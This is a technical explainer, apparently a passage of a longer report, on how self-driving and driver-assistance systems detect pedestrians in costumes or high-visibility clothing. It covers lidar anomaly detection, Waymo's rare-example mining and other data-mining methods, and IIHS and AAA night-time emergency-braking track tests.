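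But the software has to detect its own uncertainty, because a detector that labels a dinosaur as a bush with high confidence gives the car no reason to slow down. Waymo did not explain how its system identified a strange scene, how much the car slowed, what label the system gave the dinosaurs or whether the company had staged the scene. Waymo also promised in the post that its trained drivers would be extra vigilant that week, so people still backed up the software in at least some of the cars.

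### What a costume changes for each sensor

A costume affects the three kinds of sensor differently, and some evidence of a person usually survives.

| Sensor | Usual evidence of a pedestrian | What a costume can change | What it usually leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Outline of head and shoulders, face, arms and legs, ordinary clothing | Hides the face and arms; adds a tail or wings; replaces familiar colours; black cloth blends into the night | Feet on the ground, place on the pavement, other people alongside |
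| Lidar | Narrow upright shape, 1 to 2 metres tall | Laser light reflects off the costume's outer surface, so the shape becomes wider or taller; shiny or very dark material changes the strength of the return | Distance, position, walking speed |
| Radar | Fairly weak return, with small variations in speed from swinging limbs | Foil or metal parts strengthen the return; a stiff costume restricts the limbs | Overall speed; thin fabric and foam let most of the signal through |

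An inflatable dinosaur costume is easier to detect as an object than the person inside it, because it is larger and returns more lidar points. A plausible modern lidar takes measurements 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.35 degrees apart vertically. At 20 metres, its points are about 7 centimetres apart horizontally and 12 centimetres apart vertically. A person half a metre wide and 1.7 metres tall therefore returns roughly 100 points, while a costume one metre wide and 2.2 metres tall returns about 260. However, those points describe a shape that may not have been in the detector's training data.

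Size does not always distinguish a pedestrian from a vehicle. SFist's *LED Disco Dinosaur ‘Doloresaurus’ Revs Up to Roar for Halloween* (2025) describes a glowing, 15-foot-long dinosaur costume that a San Francisco lawyer wears to public events. It takes up as much of his garage as a car would, but it moves at walking pace.

A wide inflatable costume also obscures the wearer's gait, because it hides the upper legs and shortens the stride. Movement still distinguishes a costumed child from most other objects of the same size, but when the child stands waiting at the kerb, the only cues left are a strange shape and a location where people often stand.

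### Detecting an obstacle without naming it

If the detector fails on the costume, the car needs another way to find out that something solid is there. The oldest method is to cluster the lidar points, which requires no training examples at all:

1. The software estimates the road surface and removes the points that lie on it, or within perhaps 20 centimetres of it.
2. It links any two remaining points that are closer together than a set distance, say 30 centimetres. Each connected group becomes one object.
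3. It draws a box round each group and matches it to a group in the previous scan, which gives a speed and a direction.

These steps work as well for a person in a dinosaur costume on an open pavement as for a man in a suit. But at 60 metres, the rows of points in the example above are 37 centimetres apart, so a 30-centimetre limit on the gap between points would split one person into several thin objects. A larger limit avoids this but may merge a child with the parked car beside her. Removing the ground points can also remove most of a person lying on the ground, such as one of Waymo's skateboarders. Steam can form clusters too, even though a car could safely drive through it.

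Occupancy prediction replaces these hand-written rules with a trained model. The model divides the space around the car into small cells, estimates whether each is occupied or free, and usually adds a label. With 40-centimetre cells, a region 80 metres square and 6.4 metres high contains 640,000 cells, and the inflatable dinosaur fills about 35. *Gaussian Based Adaptive Multi-Modal 3D Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (2026) presents the method as a way to handle the long tail, because overturned vehicles or fallen rubble fit neither a list of object types nor a neat box. It credits Tesla's 2022 AI Day talks with encouraging the shift. Tesla's driver-assistance system relies on cameras, so it has to infer distances from images instead of measuring them with lidar, as a taxi would.

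Engineers can build much of the training data for such a model from lidar recordings, which show where surfaces were without anyone labelling them. The model's estimate of whether space is occupied or free therefore depends less on familiar categories than a detector does, but it is still learned and can be wrong about an unfamiliar shape. *OccAny* (2026) reports that existing methods generalise poorly beyond the places and camera arrangements in their training data, and proposes a model for unfamiliar ones. That model beat other general-purpose geometry models on two public datasets, but was only competitive with methods trained on the same kind of data as the test.

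A third approach gives the detector a way to report "unknown". An ordinary model has to share out its confidence among the classes it knows, even when none of them fits. Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026), in *DriveOSS*, tested several methods that turn the model's output into an anomaly score for each lidar point. The simplest uses the highest probability that the model assigns to any class k:

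anomaly score = 1 − max pₖ

Suppose the model gives a point on the dinosaur costume a 40% chance of being a pedestrian, 35% of being vegetation and 25% of being a vehicle. The score is 0.6, so with a threshold of 0.5, the software relabels the point as an outlier. If the model is instead 97% sure the point is vegetation, the score is 0.03 and the point keeps its vegetation label.

Newer methods try to correct that over-confidence. Mohan, Hindel and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Set LiDAR Panoptic Segmentation Guided by Uncertainty-Aware Learning*, train a model to estimate how much evidence it has for each class, and not only how the classes compare. In the standard form of this technique, with K classes and evidence eₖ for each,

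uncertainty = K ÷ (K + Σ eₖ)

With four classes and a total of 36 units of evidence, the uncertainty is 0.1. With 4 units it is 0.5, even if all four favour the same class. The team adds training penalties that raise uncertainty for unknown objects, and reports better results than earlier lidar methods on two datasets. *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) instead describes a model that learns a typical pattern, or prototype, for each known class, so it can flag objects that match none of them without having trained on any anomalies. The paper also includes test scenes made by inserting artificial objects into real scans. Yan and colleagues caution that inserted objects cannot fully reproduce how real materials reflect laser light, which matters for foil, fur and inflated nylon.

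Yan and colleagues used real objects instead, including chairs, ladders and shopping carts, and concluded that unseen objects remain a major challenge for current systems. They also found substantial gaps between how well models labelled familiar things and how well they picked out unfamiliar ones. Their test does not cover costumes. It treats people as a known class, so a model would score lower for flagging a person in a dinosaur suit as an outlier, although on the road that label would be much safer than "vegetation".

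All three approaches can only detect an obstacle, and the car still has to respond to it. The Los Angeles Times opinion column *Waymos are convenient, safe and increasingly obnoxious* (2026) notes that Waymo has recalled its cars to fix problems that included driving into chains, gates and telephone poles. A thin chain might slip between laser beams, but a telephone pole is solid and upright and should be easy to detect.

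### Why a person and a statue need different predictions

A car that detects only that an object is solid can avoid hitting it where it stands, but needs more information to predict where it will be three seconds later.

A car travelling at 25 mph will take 2.7 seconds to reach a motionless shape on the pavement 30 metres ahead. The shape may be a statue, but if it is a person standing one metre from the lane, they could be in the lane in 0.7 seconds at a walking speed of 1.5 metres per second. Uber's software treated unknown objects as stationary, which is right for statues but was disastrous in Tempe. Assuming instead that every unknown object may walk would make a car slow down for each bin and signboard on its route.

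Halloween makes it harder to tell people from objects, because people fill their front gardens with skeletons and inflatable monsters. A dinosaur costume and a dinosaur decoration can have practically the same surface, and so the same shape in lidar data. Location and past movement help to distinguish them. A figure that has swayed on the same spot on a lawn all evening is probably a decoration, but one that walked to the kerb ten seconds ago probably isn't. Software that discards an object's history whenever its label changes, as Uber's did, would lose the record of past movement, which is the better clue.

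The label given to an object also affects how hard the car should brake. The unknown objects in the test by Yan and colleagues include cardboard boxes, and Google's parade included a child dressed in boxes. A car might reasonably roll over an empty box if swerving would be dangerous, so mistaking a child in a costume for one could be fatal.

Waymo's current system may handle such scenes better. Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, reports that the company uses both fast and slow models to predict what other road users will do. In principle, the slower model could identify a row of people in dinosaur costumes as a group of friends on their way to a party. The faster model would still have to respond when one of them steps off the kerb. Waymo has not published results on costumes for either model.

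### What a few dozen costumes can teach a model

Suppose 36 children took part in Google's parade and each spent two minutes near a car that recorded ten frames a second. That would produce 43,200 pictures of only 36 costumes. Because successive frames are nearly identical, most of the pictures would add little variety.

Staged costume data can still be useful. A detector trained mostly on office workers may rely heavily on arms and a round head. Training it on examples labelled "pedestrian" that lack these features pushes it to give more weight to legs, height and movement, which also help it detect people in costumes absent from the training data. Engineers could measure how far this benefit extends by training on 24 of the children and testing on the other 12. They would have to split the data by child, not by frame, to keep the same costumes from appearing in both sets. They would also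 need to count false reports, since a model trained to recognise children in cardboard boxes may also mistake piles of rubbish for children.

Neither Google nor Waymo has released a detection rate for costumed people before and after training, so the claim that the recordings improved the software rests on the companies' word. Even if the software had recognised all 36 children at the parade, its true miss rate could have been as high as about 8%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That limit would apply only to similar costumes in similar conditions, which here meant close to a parked car. The parade could not show how well the software detects a child 40 metres away in the dark. It was also a poor guide to how trick-or-treaters behave, because children at an office party have no reason to sprint across a road to the next house.

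Web and news searches turn up no documented case of a driverless car hitting a person, or failing to recognise one, because of a costume. Crash databases might contain one, but crash reports don't always mention what the pedestrian was wearing, and a missed detection without a collision usually leaves no public record. Driverless cars have also had few opportunities to encounter people in Halloween costumes. Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, but if those miles were spread evenly over the year, only about 550,000 would fall on 31 October, most of them outside trick-or-treating hours. Cities sometimes keep cars away from the densest crowds, too. San Francisco had 41 car-free streets for Halloween in 2025, according to SFist.

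The Los Angeles Times column describes the clearest recent example of what Google feared in 2015, although it involved no costume. A nine-year-old darted into the street outside a Santa Monica school during morning drop-off. A Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked hard but hit the child, who was not seriously injured.

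## Searching fleet recordings for rare people and objects: Waymo's rare example mining

A taxi fleet's everyday recordings contain far more variety than staged ones, which include only the costumes somebody thought to bring. But nearly all of the fleet's footage shows ordinary traffic, and nobody has labelled it. Engineers call the search for examples worth labelling data mining.

Jiang and colleagues at Waymo, who distinguished rare objects from hard ones, published one of the most fully documented methods for this search, called rare example mining. Because a costumed pedestrian has the same label as any other pedestrian, the team used the detector itself to measure how unusual each object is.

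### A score for rareness

The scoring takes five steps:

1. Engineers train a detector on a small pool of fully labelled recordings.
2. They run it on that pool and on a much larger unlabelled one. For every object it reports, they cut the matching patch out of the detector's last internal map, which represents the scene from above, and condense the patch into a list of numbers called a feature vector.
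3. They reduce each vector to ten numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which objects differ most, and put the ten on a common scale.
4. They train a second model, a normalizing flow, to estimate how densely objects are packed around any point in this ten-dimensional space.
5. They score each object x by its rareness, r = −log p(x), where p is the estimated density.

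A normalizing flow is a reversible function that bends and stretches a complicated cloud of points until it resembles a standard bell curve. The density of a bell curve is easy to calculate at any point, so engineers can work backwards to the density of the original cloud. If the function f moves an object from x to z = f(x), then

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det(dz/dx)|

The first term is high when the object lands near the middle of the bell curve. The second corrects for the stretching. It raises the density where the function has pulled a tight cluster apart, because the original points were closer together than the new ones. Training adjusts the flow's settings to make the average log p(x) over the real objects as high as possible.

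Suppose each object is described by one number, x, and the flow is z = (x − 5) ÷ 2, so the correction is log ½ = −0.69 everywhere. An ordinary pedestrian at x = 5 maps to z = 0, where log p(z) is −0.92, and gets a rareness of 1.6. Someone in a dinosaur costume at x = 13 maps to z = 4, where log p(z) is −8.92, and gets 9.6. Objects are about 3,000 times sparser around the person in the costume than around the ordinary pedestrian. A real flow stretches different regions by different amounts, so it can fit several clusters at once.

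Flows that other researchers had trained directly on image pixels mostly learned how neighbouring pixels go together, and some rated unfamiliar pictures as more probable than familiar ones. The detector's features work better because they group objects by properties that matter for detection. However, a costume stands out only if it changes those features. If it doesn't, the detector may be handling the person normally or confusing them with something common.

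The vehicles with the highest scores included flatbed trailers, a truck's loading ramp and a motorcycle underneath a trailer. Some were labelling mistakes in Waymo's dataset. Finding these mistakes is useful, but it uses part of the budget for new examples.

### Disagreement among five detectors

The team's other method doesn't need a flow. They trained five detectors of identical design from different random starting points and compared the confidence scores that each gave to the same object. If detector j gives object i the score sᵢⱼ, and the average of the five is s̄ᵢ, the disagreement is

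vᵢ = ⅕ Σⱼ (sᵢⱼ − s̄ᵢ)²

A detector that misses the object contributes a score of zero. Scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.1 and 0 average 0.5 and give a disagreement of 0.14, while five scores of 0.9 give a disagreement of zero. The idea is that detectors give similar scores to an object that resembles many of their training examples, and more varied scores to an unfamiliar one.

To exclude hard objects, the team multiplied the disagreement by a filter that is 1 for objects closer than 50 metres with more than 200 lidar points, and 0 for all others. The combined method applies this filter to the flow's ranking instead.

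### Dividing the labelling between people and software

Human labellers receive the objects rarest first. A labeller checks that the object exists, then marks it in every frame where it appears. This series of marks is called a track, and labelling tools make a whole track cheaper to label than the same number of separate frames. The software then removes all other detections of that object, so the next item in the queue is a different object. The process continues until the budget runs out.

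The other objects in those scenes still need labels, because a detector trained on a scene with unmarked pedestrians would learn to treat them as background. An auto-labeller, a larger model, provides these labels. It runs offline, so it has time to combine five successive lidar frames, while the ordinary detector uses one. It then links its detections into tracks and refines the boxes. Where a human-labelled track overlaps an automatic one, the human track replaces the automatic one. Engineers then retrain the detector on the merged labels.

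The auto-labeller learned from the same small pool as the detector and had the same gaps, so its labels could replace human ones for common vehicles but not for unusual ones. With automatic labels alone, AP on ordinary-sized vehicles reached 0.910, slightly above the 0.900 reached when people labelled everything. On vehicles longer than 7 metres, AP was 0.419 with automatic labels and 0.602 with human labels.

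### Results on large vehicles

In the main experiment, the team treated a random 10% of the training recordings in Waymo's public dataset as labelled and hid the labels of the rest. Each method could then choose 1,268 of the remaining tracks, about 3%, for human labelling.

| How the 1,268 tracks were chosen | Large vehicles among them | AP, all vehicles | AP, large vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None chosen; 10% labelled | – | 0.845 | 0.378 |
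| At random | 2.6% | 0.873 | 0.355 |
| The detector's worst errors | – | 0.865 | 0.341 |
| Disagreement, no filter | 13.7% | 0.869 | 0.353 |
| Disagreement, filtered | 24.6% | 0.886 | 0.478 |
| Flow | 30.6% | 0.882 | 0.483 |
| Largest detected boxes | – | 0.865 | 0.498 |
| Flow, filtered, plus auto-labeller | 31.9% | 0.904 | 0.571 |
| Everything labelled by people | – | 0.895 | 0.602 |

The combined method found about 400 large vehicles, while random choice found about 33. In the paper's headline comparison, AP on large vehicles rose 31%, from about 0.436 with automatic labelling alone to 0.571 with the combined method. (The paper's detailed results give 0.419 as the starting point, which would make the gain a little larger.) With twice the budget, AP reached 0.612, matching full labelling with 16% of the human labels. Under a stricter test, in which a detection had to overlap the real object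 by 70% instead of half, the combined method fell short of full labelling on large vehicles, scoring between 0.415 and 0.443, depending on the budget, compared with 0.458.

Choosing the detector's worst errors left its AP on large vehicles lower than before any mining. This happened even though the team gave the method an unfair advantage by letting it use the hidden labels to pick exactly those vehicles that the detector had got wrong or was unsure about. Most of a detector's errors concern hard objects, and extra labels do little for those. For example, if only three or four laser points come from the roof of a car behind a van, labelling them does not make them easier to recognize as a car.

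Selecting examples by disagreement alone did no better on large vehicles than choosing them at random. Filtering out distant and sparsely measured objects, with no other change, raised AP from 0.353 to 0.478. A developer who sends every known failure to the labellers is therefore likely to spend most of the money on examples that barely improve the detector.

It is much less certain how far these results apply to people in costumes, because the team used size as a stand-in for rareness, and large vehicles are only mildly rare, at about 4% of the total. Engineers who cared only about large vehicles would hardly need a flow, since choosing the largest boxes gave an AP of 0.498 on them, better than the flow or the filtered disagreement without the auto-labeller. The argument for rare example mining is that it also finds kinds of object that nobody has listed in advance. The table supports this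 only indirectly, by showing that the flow and the filtered disagreement did better than the size rule across all vehicles. The whole dataset amounts to less than six and a half hours of driving, so it may contain very few costumes or none, and the team names the scale of the data as a limitation.

### Results on pedestrians

The paper's appendix repeats the experiment with pedestrians. This time the team chose 10% of the remaining tracks and lowered the filter's minimum from 200 lidar points to 10, because a person returns far fewer points than a car. They defined rare pedestrians as the 5% with the highest flow scores, since height or width would have been a poor guide to rarity.

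AP on the pedestrians whom the flow rated as rarest was 0.038 with randomly chosen tracks, 0.060 with mined tracks and only 0.111 with full labelling. Mining closed roughly 30% of the gap between random choice and full labelling, whereas for large vehicles it closed about four-fifths of the gap between automatic and full labelling. Across all pedestrians, AP was 0.705 with random tracks, 0.729 with mined tracks and 0.757 with full labelling. The more worrying result is that the detector almost completely failed on the rarest pedestrians even with every available label.

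That figure probably overstates the danger somewhat. The rarest vehicles included labelling mistakes, and the rarest pedestrians may too, in which case some of the "missed" people were never there. Others may be hard to detect rather than rare. The test also makes the mining method look better than it is, because the same flow score selected the training tracks and defined the test group. The team did not count how many people in either group wore a costume or otherwise looked unusual to a human. The paper opens with Halloween costumes, but the small gain it reports is on a test group that may not include any.

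### Describing each frame in words

The flow measures how unusual an example is using only information from the detector. *VLMine* (Ye, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) uses a vision-language model as an outside source of knowledge. The team, working at Cruise, prompted the model to describe any uncommon vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists in each camera image. A language model condensed the descriptions into keywords and discarded those unrelated to road users. The team then counted how often each keyword occurred in the whole collection and ranked every frame by its least common keyword.

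Suppose a frame yields "pedestrian", which occurs 400,000 times in the collection, "bus", which occurs 20,000 times, and "dinosaur costume", which occurs three times. Ranking by the average count, about 140,000, would place the frame among ordinary ones, while ranking by the minimum, three, puts it near the top of the list. The team counted keywords instead of asking the model which frames were rare because the model's estimates of rarity come from the internet. Snowploughs, for example, might be common online but absent from a fleet's recordings in Arizona.

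They tested this on Waymo's dataset with the same 10% split and 3% budget, and used short pedestrians as the rare group. The comparison method was disagreement among five detectors. (The paper calls it D-REM, which is Jiang and colleagues' name for the flow, so it remains unclear whether the keywords would also beat the flow.)

| Method | AP, all pedestrians | AP, up to 1.4 m tall | AP, up to 1.2 m tall |
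|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among detectors | 0.664 | 0.152 | 0.104 |
| Keywords | 0.652 | 0.187 | 0.096 |
| Both combined | 0.654 | 0.216 | 0.116 |

The team combined the two scores without choosing weights for them. They first took every frame that no other frame matched or beat on both scores, then removed those frames and repeated the process until they had used up the budget. The combination worked best for short pedestrians, probably because the two methods make different mistakes. It slightly reduced accuracy on pedestrians as a whole.

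The descriptions were often wrong. The model described a badly parked van but missed the fire engine in the same scene, and it mistook a yellow wall for a yellow truck. It also often added a dog to descriptions of busy city streets. Ye and colleagues argue that such invented objects do little harm, because the dog appears in so many descriptions that "dog" no longer counts as rare. This is convincing for inventions that repeat, but it also means that a real dog in the road would no longer stand out.

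Later systems analyze individual objects more closely. Tsujimoto (2025), in *Concept-based Explainable Data Mining with VLM for 3D Detection*, used an ordinary image detector to cut objects out of more than 40,000 pictures, picked out the roughly 10,000 objects that looked least like the others, and had a vision-language model caption them. Training on scenes chosen for their bicycles gave an AP of 0.112 on bicycles, compared with 0.075 for the same amount of randomly chosen data. Pedestrian AP did not improve, at 0.732 with random data and 0.729 or 0.730 with the two mining strategies. This is unsurprising because the rare-object search discards any object whose caption matches a common category, and "pedestrian" is one of those categories. The search would therefore keep a person in a dinosaur costume only if the model did not caption them as a pedestrian.

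*Semantic-Drive* (Guillen-Perez, 2025) uses a detector that accepts category names in plain text, with its threshold set very low, at 0.15. The detector therefore reports many things that aren't there, and vision-language models check each weak report against the picture, for example to tell a person from a poster. On an annotated reference set, the system found 96.6% of what it should have, against 47.5% for a search with CLIP, a widely used model that matches pictures to text. CLIP can find pictures that contain a pedestrian and a road, but often can't tell whether the pedestrian is in the lane or on the pavement. The low threshold is practical because the search runs offline, where a false report doesn't make a car brake and only takes up some computing time and occasionally a labeller's attention.

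### Searching by picture, by text and by rule

The methods described so far look for anything unusual, but engineers often want more examples of something specific, such as people carrying skateboards. They used to write rules to find them. To find scooter riders, Waymo's engineers might have searched for objects of a certain height moving at up to 20 mph, which would also have returned many other things.

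Waymo's *Seeing is Knowing* (2020) describes the search tool that replaced such rules. The tool converts every object in the company's driving logs into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar objects. An engineer can submit a photograph from the internet or a drawing and get the most similar objects within seconds. Engineers can also search for fine-grained categories, such as a breed of dog, or for words in the scene, such as "oversized" on the back of a truck. At the time, the logs covered 20 million miles and billions of objects. Waymo did not report what share of the relevant objects a search finds.

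Motional's system, Omnitag, also works from examples. Ho (2025), in *Technical Speaking*, explains that hand-written rules can only use the attributes that somebody decided to extract, and that they become brittle as they accumulate. Omnitag instead stores video, audio, lidar and other data as embeddings. An engineer starts with a handful of clips, say of people in costumes. The system finds similar and dissimilar clips, the engineer marks them right or wrong, and a small model learns the distinction. That model can then tag the whole store without processing the raw recordings again. Ho doesn't report how accurate the tags are. Motional has since released a dataset of 20,000 rare clips, totaling 105 hours, which it selected from 10,000 hours of human driving. The company lists unusual pedestrian activity among the contents.

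A request can also describe what people are doing. *RefAV* (2025) provides 10,000 plain-language requests for testing such searches and reports that using vision-language models directly gave poor results. In its method, a language model writes a short program from ready-made building blocks. For "pedestrian crossing in front of a turning car", the program would collect all pedestrian tracks, keep those that enter the road, and then keep only those that pass ahead of a turning vehicle. *SMc2f* (2026), which refines the approach, states that the search must return whether the event occurs in a recording, when it starts and ends, and which road users take part.

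Such a program works on boxes with positions and speeds, so it can find a person walking in the road but not one dressed as a dinosaur. *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge* (2026) adds functions that query a vision-language model about appearance. The tracks are also unreliable, according to the paper, because some objects are missing and some tracks break into fragments or swap identities partway through.

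*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo searched 6,391,012 miles of driving using rules and a language model. The rules used automatic labels to find situations such as uniformed people directing traffic or pedestrians behaving unexpectedly, and Google's Gemini searched for particular rare objects. This left 6,888 miles, about 0.1% of the total. Human reviewers then rejected 70% of that, leaving 0.03%.

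Xu and colleagues take 0.03% as the frequency of such situations in daily driving, but it is better read as a minimum. Reviewers measured false alarms by checking what the search had found, but they did not check the other 6.38 million miles for situations it had missed. None of the published rules for pedestrians concerns clothing or body shape, so only the Gemini search could have found a person in a costume who behaved normally, and only if somebody had asked it to look for costumes.

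Every specific search has that weakness. Ed Olson, the chief executive of the self-driving company May Mobility, told Tech Brew that trying to collect every edge case is like playing Pokémon, and that it fails because new situations keep arriving. He favours systems that can reason about unfamiliar scenes, which is how his company presents its own approach. But collecting rare examples is compatible with that approach, because a system cannot reason about a person it has not detected.

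### Triggers in customers' cars and reports from people

A robotaxi company owns its cars and can copy their recordings at the depot. Ordinary cars with driver assistance belong to customers and can't upload everything their cameras record, so some of the selection has to happen in the car. Tesla has described doing this with triggers, small tests that run during driving and save a clip when a condition is met. A trigger might save a clip when the driver brakes hard and the software would not have, or when a detected object flickers in and out of view.

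A braking trigger uses the driver as an independent detector. If a driver brakes for a person in a costume whom the software has missed, the clip captures a failure that engineers need to see. But drivers brake for many other reasons, and Guillen-Perez describes searches for hard braking as brittle and imprecise about timing. The trigger also depends on an attentive driver, which the test car in Tempe did not have. No one brakes for a person who stays on the pavement, although a recording of that person would be just as useful for training and much safer to obtain. There is little public evidence of how many misread pedestrians these triggers catch.

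Test operators, remote assistants and riders can also report failures in their own words, which may include details that no rule would capture. These reports only help if somebody acts on them. Before the Tempe crash, Uber had not adapted its software to the jaywalkers its operators routinely met. Riders in a driverless taxi mostly notice what the car does, so the ride feels normal to them if the car passes a costumed pedestrian at a safe distance without detecting the person.

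### People whom the detector never marked

The most dangerous case, a person the car's detector misses entirely, is also the hardest to find because many of these searches start from the detector's output.

| Method | What it searches | Can it find a person the car's detector never marked? |
|---|---|---|
| Flow score | Objects the detector reported | No |
| Disagreement among detectors | Objects that at least one of the five reported | Only if another of the five marked the person |
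| Keywords for each frame | Whole camera pictures | Yes, if the description mentions the person |
| Captions for cut-out objects | Objects that a separate image detector reported | Only if that detector marked the person |
| Programs over tracks | Tracks from the perception system | No |
| Braking trigger | The driver's actions | Yes, if the driver saw the person and braked |
| Reports from people | Whatever someone noticed | Yes, if someone noticed the failure |

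Disagreement is least useful when all the detectors fail together. If all five miss a person, their scores are all zero, so they disagree no more than if they had all recognised the person with equal confidence. Five copies of one design, trained on the same recordings, are quite likely to miss the same people. *Mcity Data Engine* (2025), an open-source system for selecting training data, instead combines several different detectors that accept category names in plain text. Their training differs more, so one of them is more likely to mark a person whom the others miss.

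Labelling whole tracks recovers some of the examples the flow cannot find. If the detector misses a costumed child at 40 metres but detects her at 15, the flow can score that one detection. The labeller then marks her in the earlier frames too, which are the most useful for training the detector. This doesn't help with a person the detector misses in every frame. To find those people, engineers could search the lidar data for clusters of points that moved at walking speed but never received a label. That search would also return dogs, shopping trolleys and blowing rubbish, and it would miss anyone who stood still.

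Engineers can estimate how many people two separate searches have both missed, using a method that biologists use to count animals. Suppose the car's detector marks 980 people in a set of recordings, a separate search marks 900, and 890 people are on both lists. Together the lists contain 990 people. If the two searches miss people independently, the true total is about

980 × 900 ÷ 890 ≈ 991,

so about one person is missing from both. But the searches are unlikely to be independent. Two models that have both learned from ordinary pedestrians will tend to miss the same child in a cardboard box, and the formula will then give too low a number.

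Having people label a random sample of frames from scratch avoids that problem, because no model affects which frames are chosen. It is expensive, and it works better for common failures than rare ones. If one pedestrian in 200 looks unusual, as in the invented test described earlier, a sample of 10,000 pedestrians would include about 50 unusual-looking people, enough to estimate roughly how often the detector misses them. If one in a million wears a dinosaur costume, the same sample would almost certainly include none.

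## High-visibility clothing: track tests that dressed the mannequin differently

Costumed pedestrians are rare, but road workers wear reflective clothing every night so that drivers will notice them. In two American track studies, some cars' automatic emergency braking responded worse to a mannequin in such clothing than to the same mannequin in ordinary or black clothes. This fault is hard to find in fleet recordings, because the pedestrians in them differ in much more than their clothes. On a track, testers can change the outfit while keeping the road, speed and mannequin the same. The cars tested were all ordinary models with driver assistance, not driverless taxis.

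### Four outfits, three cars

Kidd and Spivey (2024), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester, all 2023 models. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund. Each car approached at 25 mph at night while an adult-sized mannequin crossed its path at a right angle. The mannequin wore one of four outfits:

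- a black sweatshirt and black trousers;
- the same black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints;
- a reflective jacket with black trousers;
- a white sweatshirt and white trousers.

The material was retroreflective, meaning it sends light back towards its source, so it looks bright to a driver whose headlights are on it. The strips followed a pattern common on road workers' outfits, although those are usually orange or yellow rather than black. Safety clothing has strips at the joints because people quickly recognise a person from a few bright points moving there.

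The researchers used light towers to set the light level at the crosswalk to 0, 10 or 20 lux. The federal government recommends 20 lux. The cars used low beams for all twelve combinations of outfit and lighting. The researchers also tested high beams, but only with the black outfit on the unlit road.

The Honda CR-V hit the mannequin in 84% of its runs, the Mazda CX-5 in 88% and the Subaru Forester in 2%. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average speed reduction for each combination. The table shows the Honda and Mazda on low beams.

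| Car | Crosswalk lighting | Black | Black with reflective strips | Reflective jacket | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 0% | 53% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 0% | 58% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 0% | 62% | 32% |

The clearest comparison is between the two black outfits at 20 lux, because only the strips differ. When the mannequin wore plain black, the Mazda slowed from 25 mph to about 4 mph on average, and the Honda slowed to about 15 mph. Neither car slowed at all when the black clothes had strips on them.

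The reflective jacket had a less consistent effect. It helped the Mazda on the unlit and dimly lit road but made it slow less at 20 lux, and the Honda never slowed for it. Extra street lighting did not always help either. The Honda slowed less for white clothes at 20 lux than at 10, and the Mazda responded slightly worse to them as the light increased.

Some of these differences may be chance. The Forester's single collision made up 2% of its runs, which implies between 40 and 66 runs per car, or about three to five for each combination, so a difference between 38% and 32% means little. The zeros are more convincing, because neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed for the mannequin wearing the strips at any of the three lighting levels.

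The Forester stopped every time except in one run with the strips at 10 lux. According to IIHS, it slowed by more than 80% in that run, but the institute's table gives 82% as the average for that combination of clothing and lighting. If there were four runs and the car stopped fully in three, an average of 82% would mean that it slowed by only 28% in the fourth. The two figures agree only if the testers ran that combination once.

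In earlier IIHS ratings for night-time pedestrian braking, the Forester had earned "superior", the top rating, and the CR-V "advanced", one step below. Every mannequin in the rating test wears a black shirt and blue trousers. Buyers could not have known from the CR-V's rating how it would respond to reflective strips.

On the unlit road with low beams, the CR-V did not slow even for the plain black outfit, though it slowed by 40% with high beams. The rating also hid this more basic weakness. IIHS ran its night rating tests with both headlight settings and included a pedestrian walking along the road, so a car could offset a poor result in one condition with good results in others.

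### The same clothes by day and by night

In *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), AAA, the American motorists' association, tested four cars with a mannequin in a complete set of work clothing. The fluorescent shirt and trousers had retroreflective material and met ANSI Class 3, a national standard for high-visibility clothing. The cars were a 2024 Honda Accord and 2025 versions of the Toyota Camry, Chevrolet Malibu and Tesla Model 3.

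The cars drove at 25 mph towards a mannequin that crossed at walking pace. At night they used low beams, with no street lighting. If a car gave a warning, its driver lifted off the accelerator within half a second but did not brake or steer. AAA made five valid runs for each car in each condition.

| Car | Night, ordinary clothes: braked / avoided collision | Night, high-visibility: braked / avoided collision | Day, ordinary clothes: avoided collision | Day, high-visibility: avoided collision |
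|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 3 / 2 | 0 / 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Toyota Camry | 5 / 5 | 5 / 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 4 / 1 | 5 / 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 5 / 4 | 5 / 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Total of 20 | 17 / 12 | 15 / 13 | 18 | 19 |

At night, the four cars together avoided 12 collisions (2 + 5 + 1 + 4) when the mannequin wore ordinary clothes and 13 (0 + 5 + 3 + 5) when it wore high-visibility clothes. The average improved slightly because the Tesla and the Malibu did better. Their improvement would not protect a road worker in front of the Accord, which neither warned nor braked in any of the five high-visibility runs and hit the mannequin at about 25 mph each time.

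Five runs can show that a failure is possible, but they give only a rough idea of how often it happens. If the Accord responded to this outfit 45% of the time, it would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of failing to respond five times in a row. The comparison between outfits is also uncertain. If clothing made no difference and the Accord would have braked in three of its ten night runs regardless, there would be a one-in-12 chance that all three were runs with ordinary clothes.

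Chance is an unlikely explanation, because another Honda, the CR-V, also failed to slow for any reflective outfit in the IIHS tests, which used a different track and a different mannequin. The two models may not share the same software, but together the tests give much stronger reason for concern about Honda's systems than either does alone.

The Camry's perfect score has the same statistical limit, since a car that failed 45% of the time could pass five runs by luck. AAA's braking measurements are more informative than the score. In all 20 runs, by day and night and in both outfits, the Camry began braking between 12.0 and 14.5 metres from the mannequin. That distance would probably have varied more if the system had been close to missing the mannequin.

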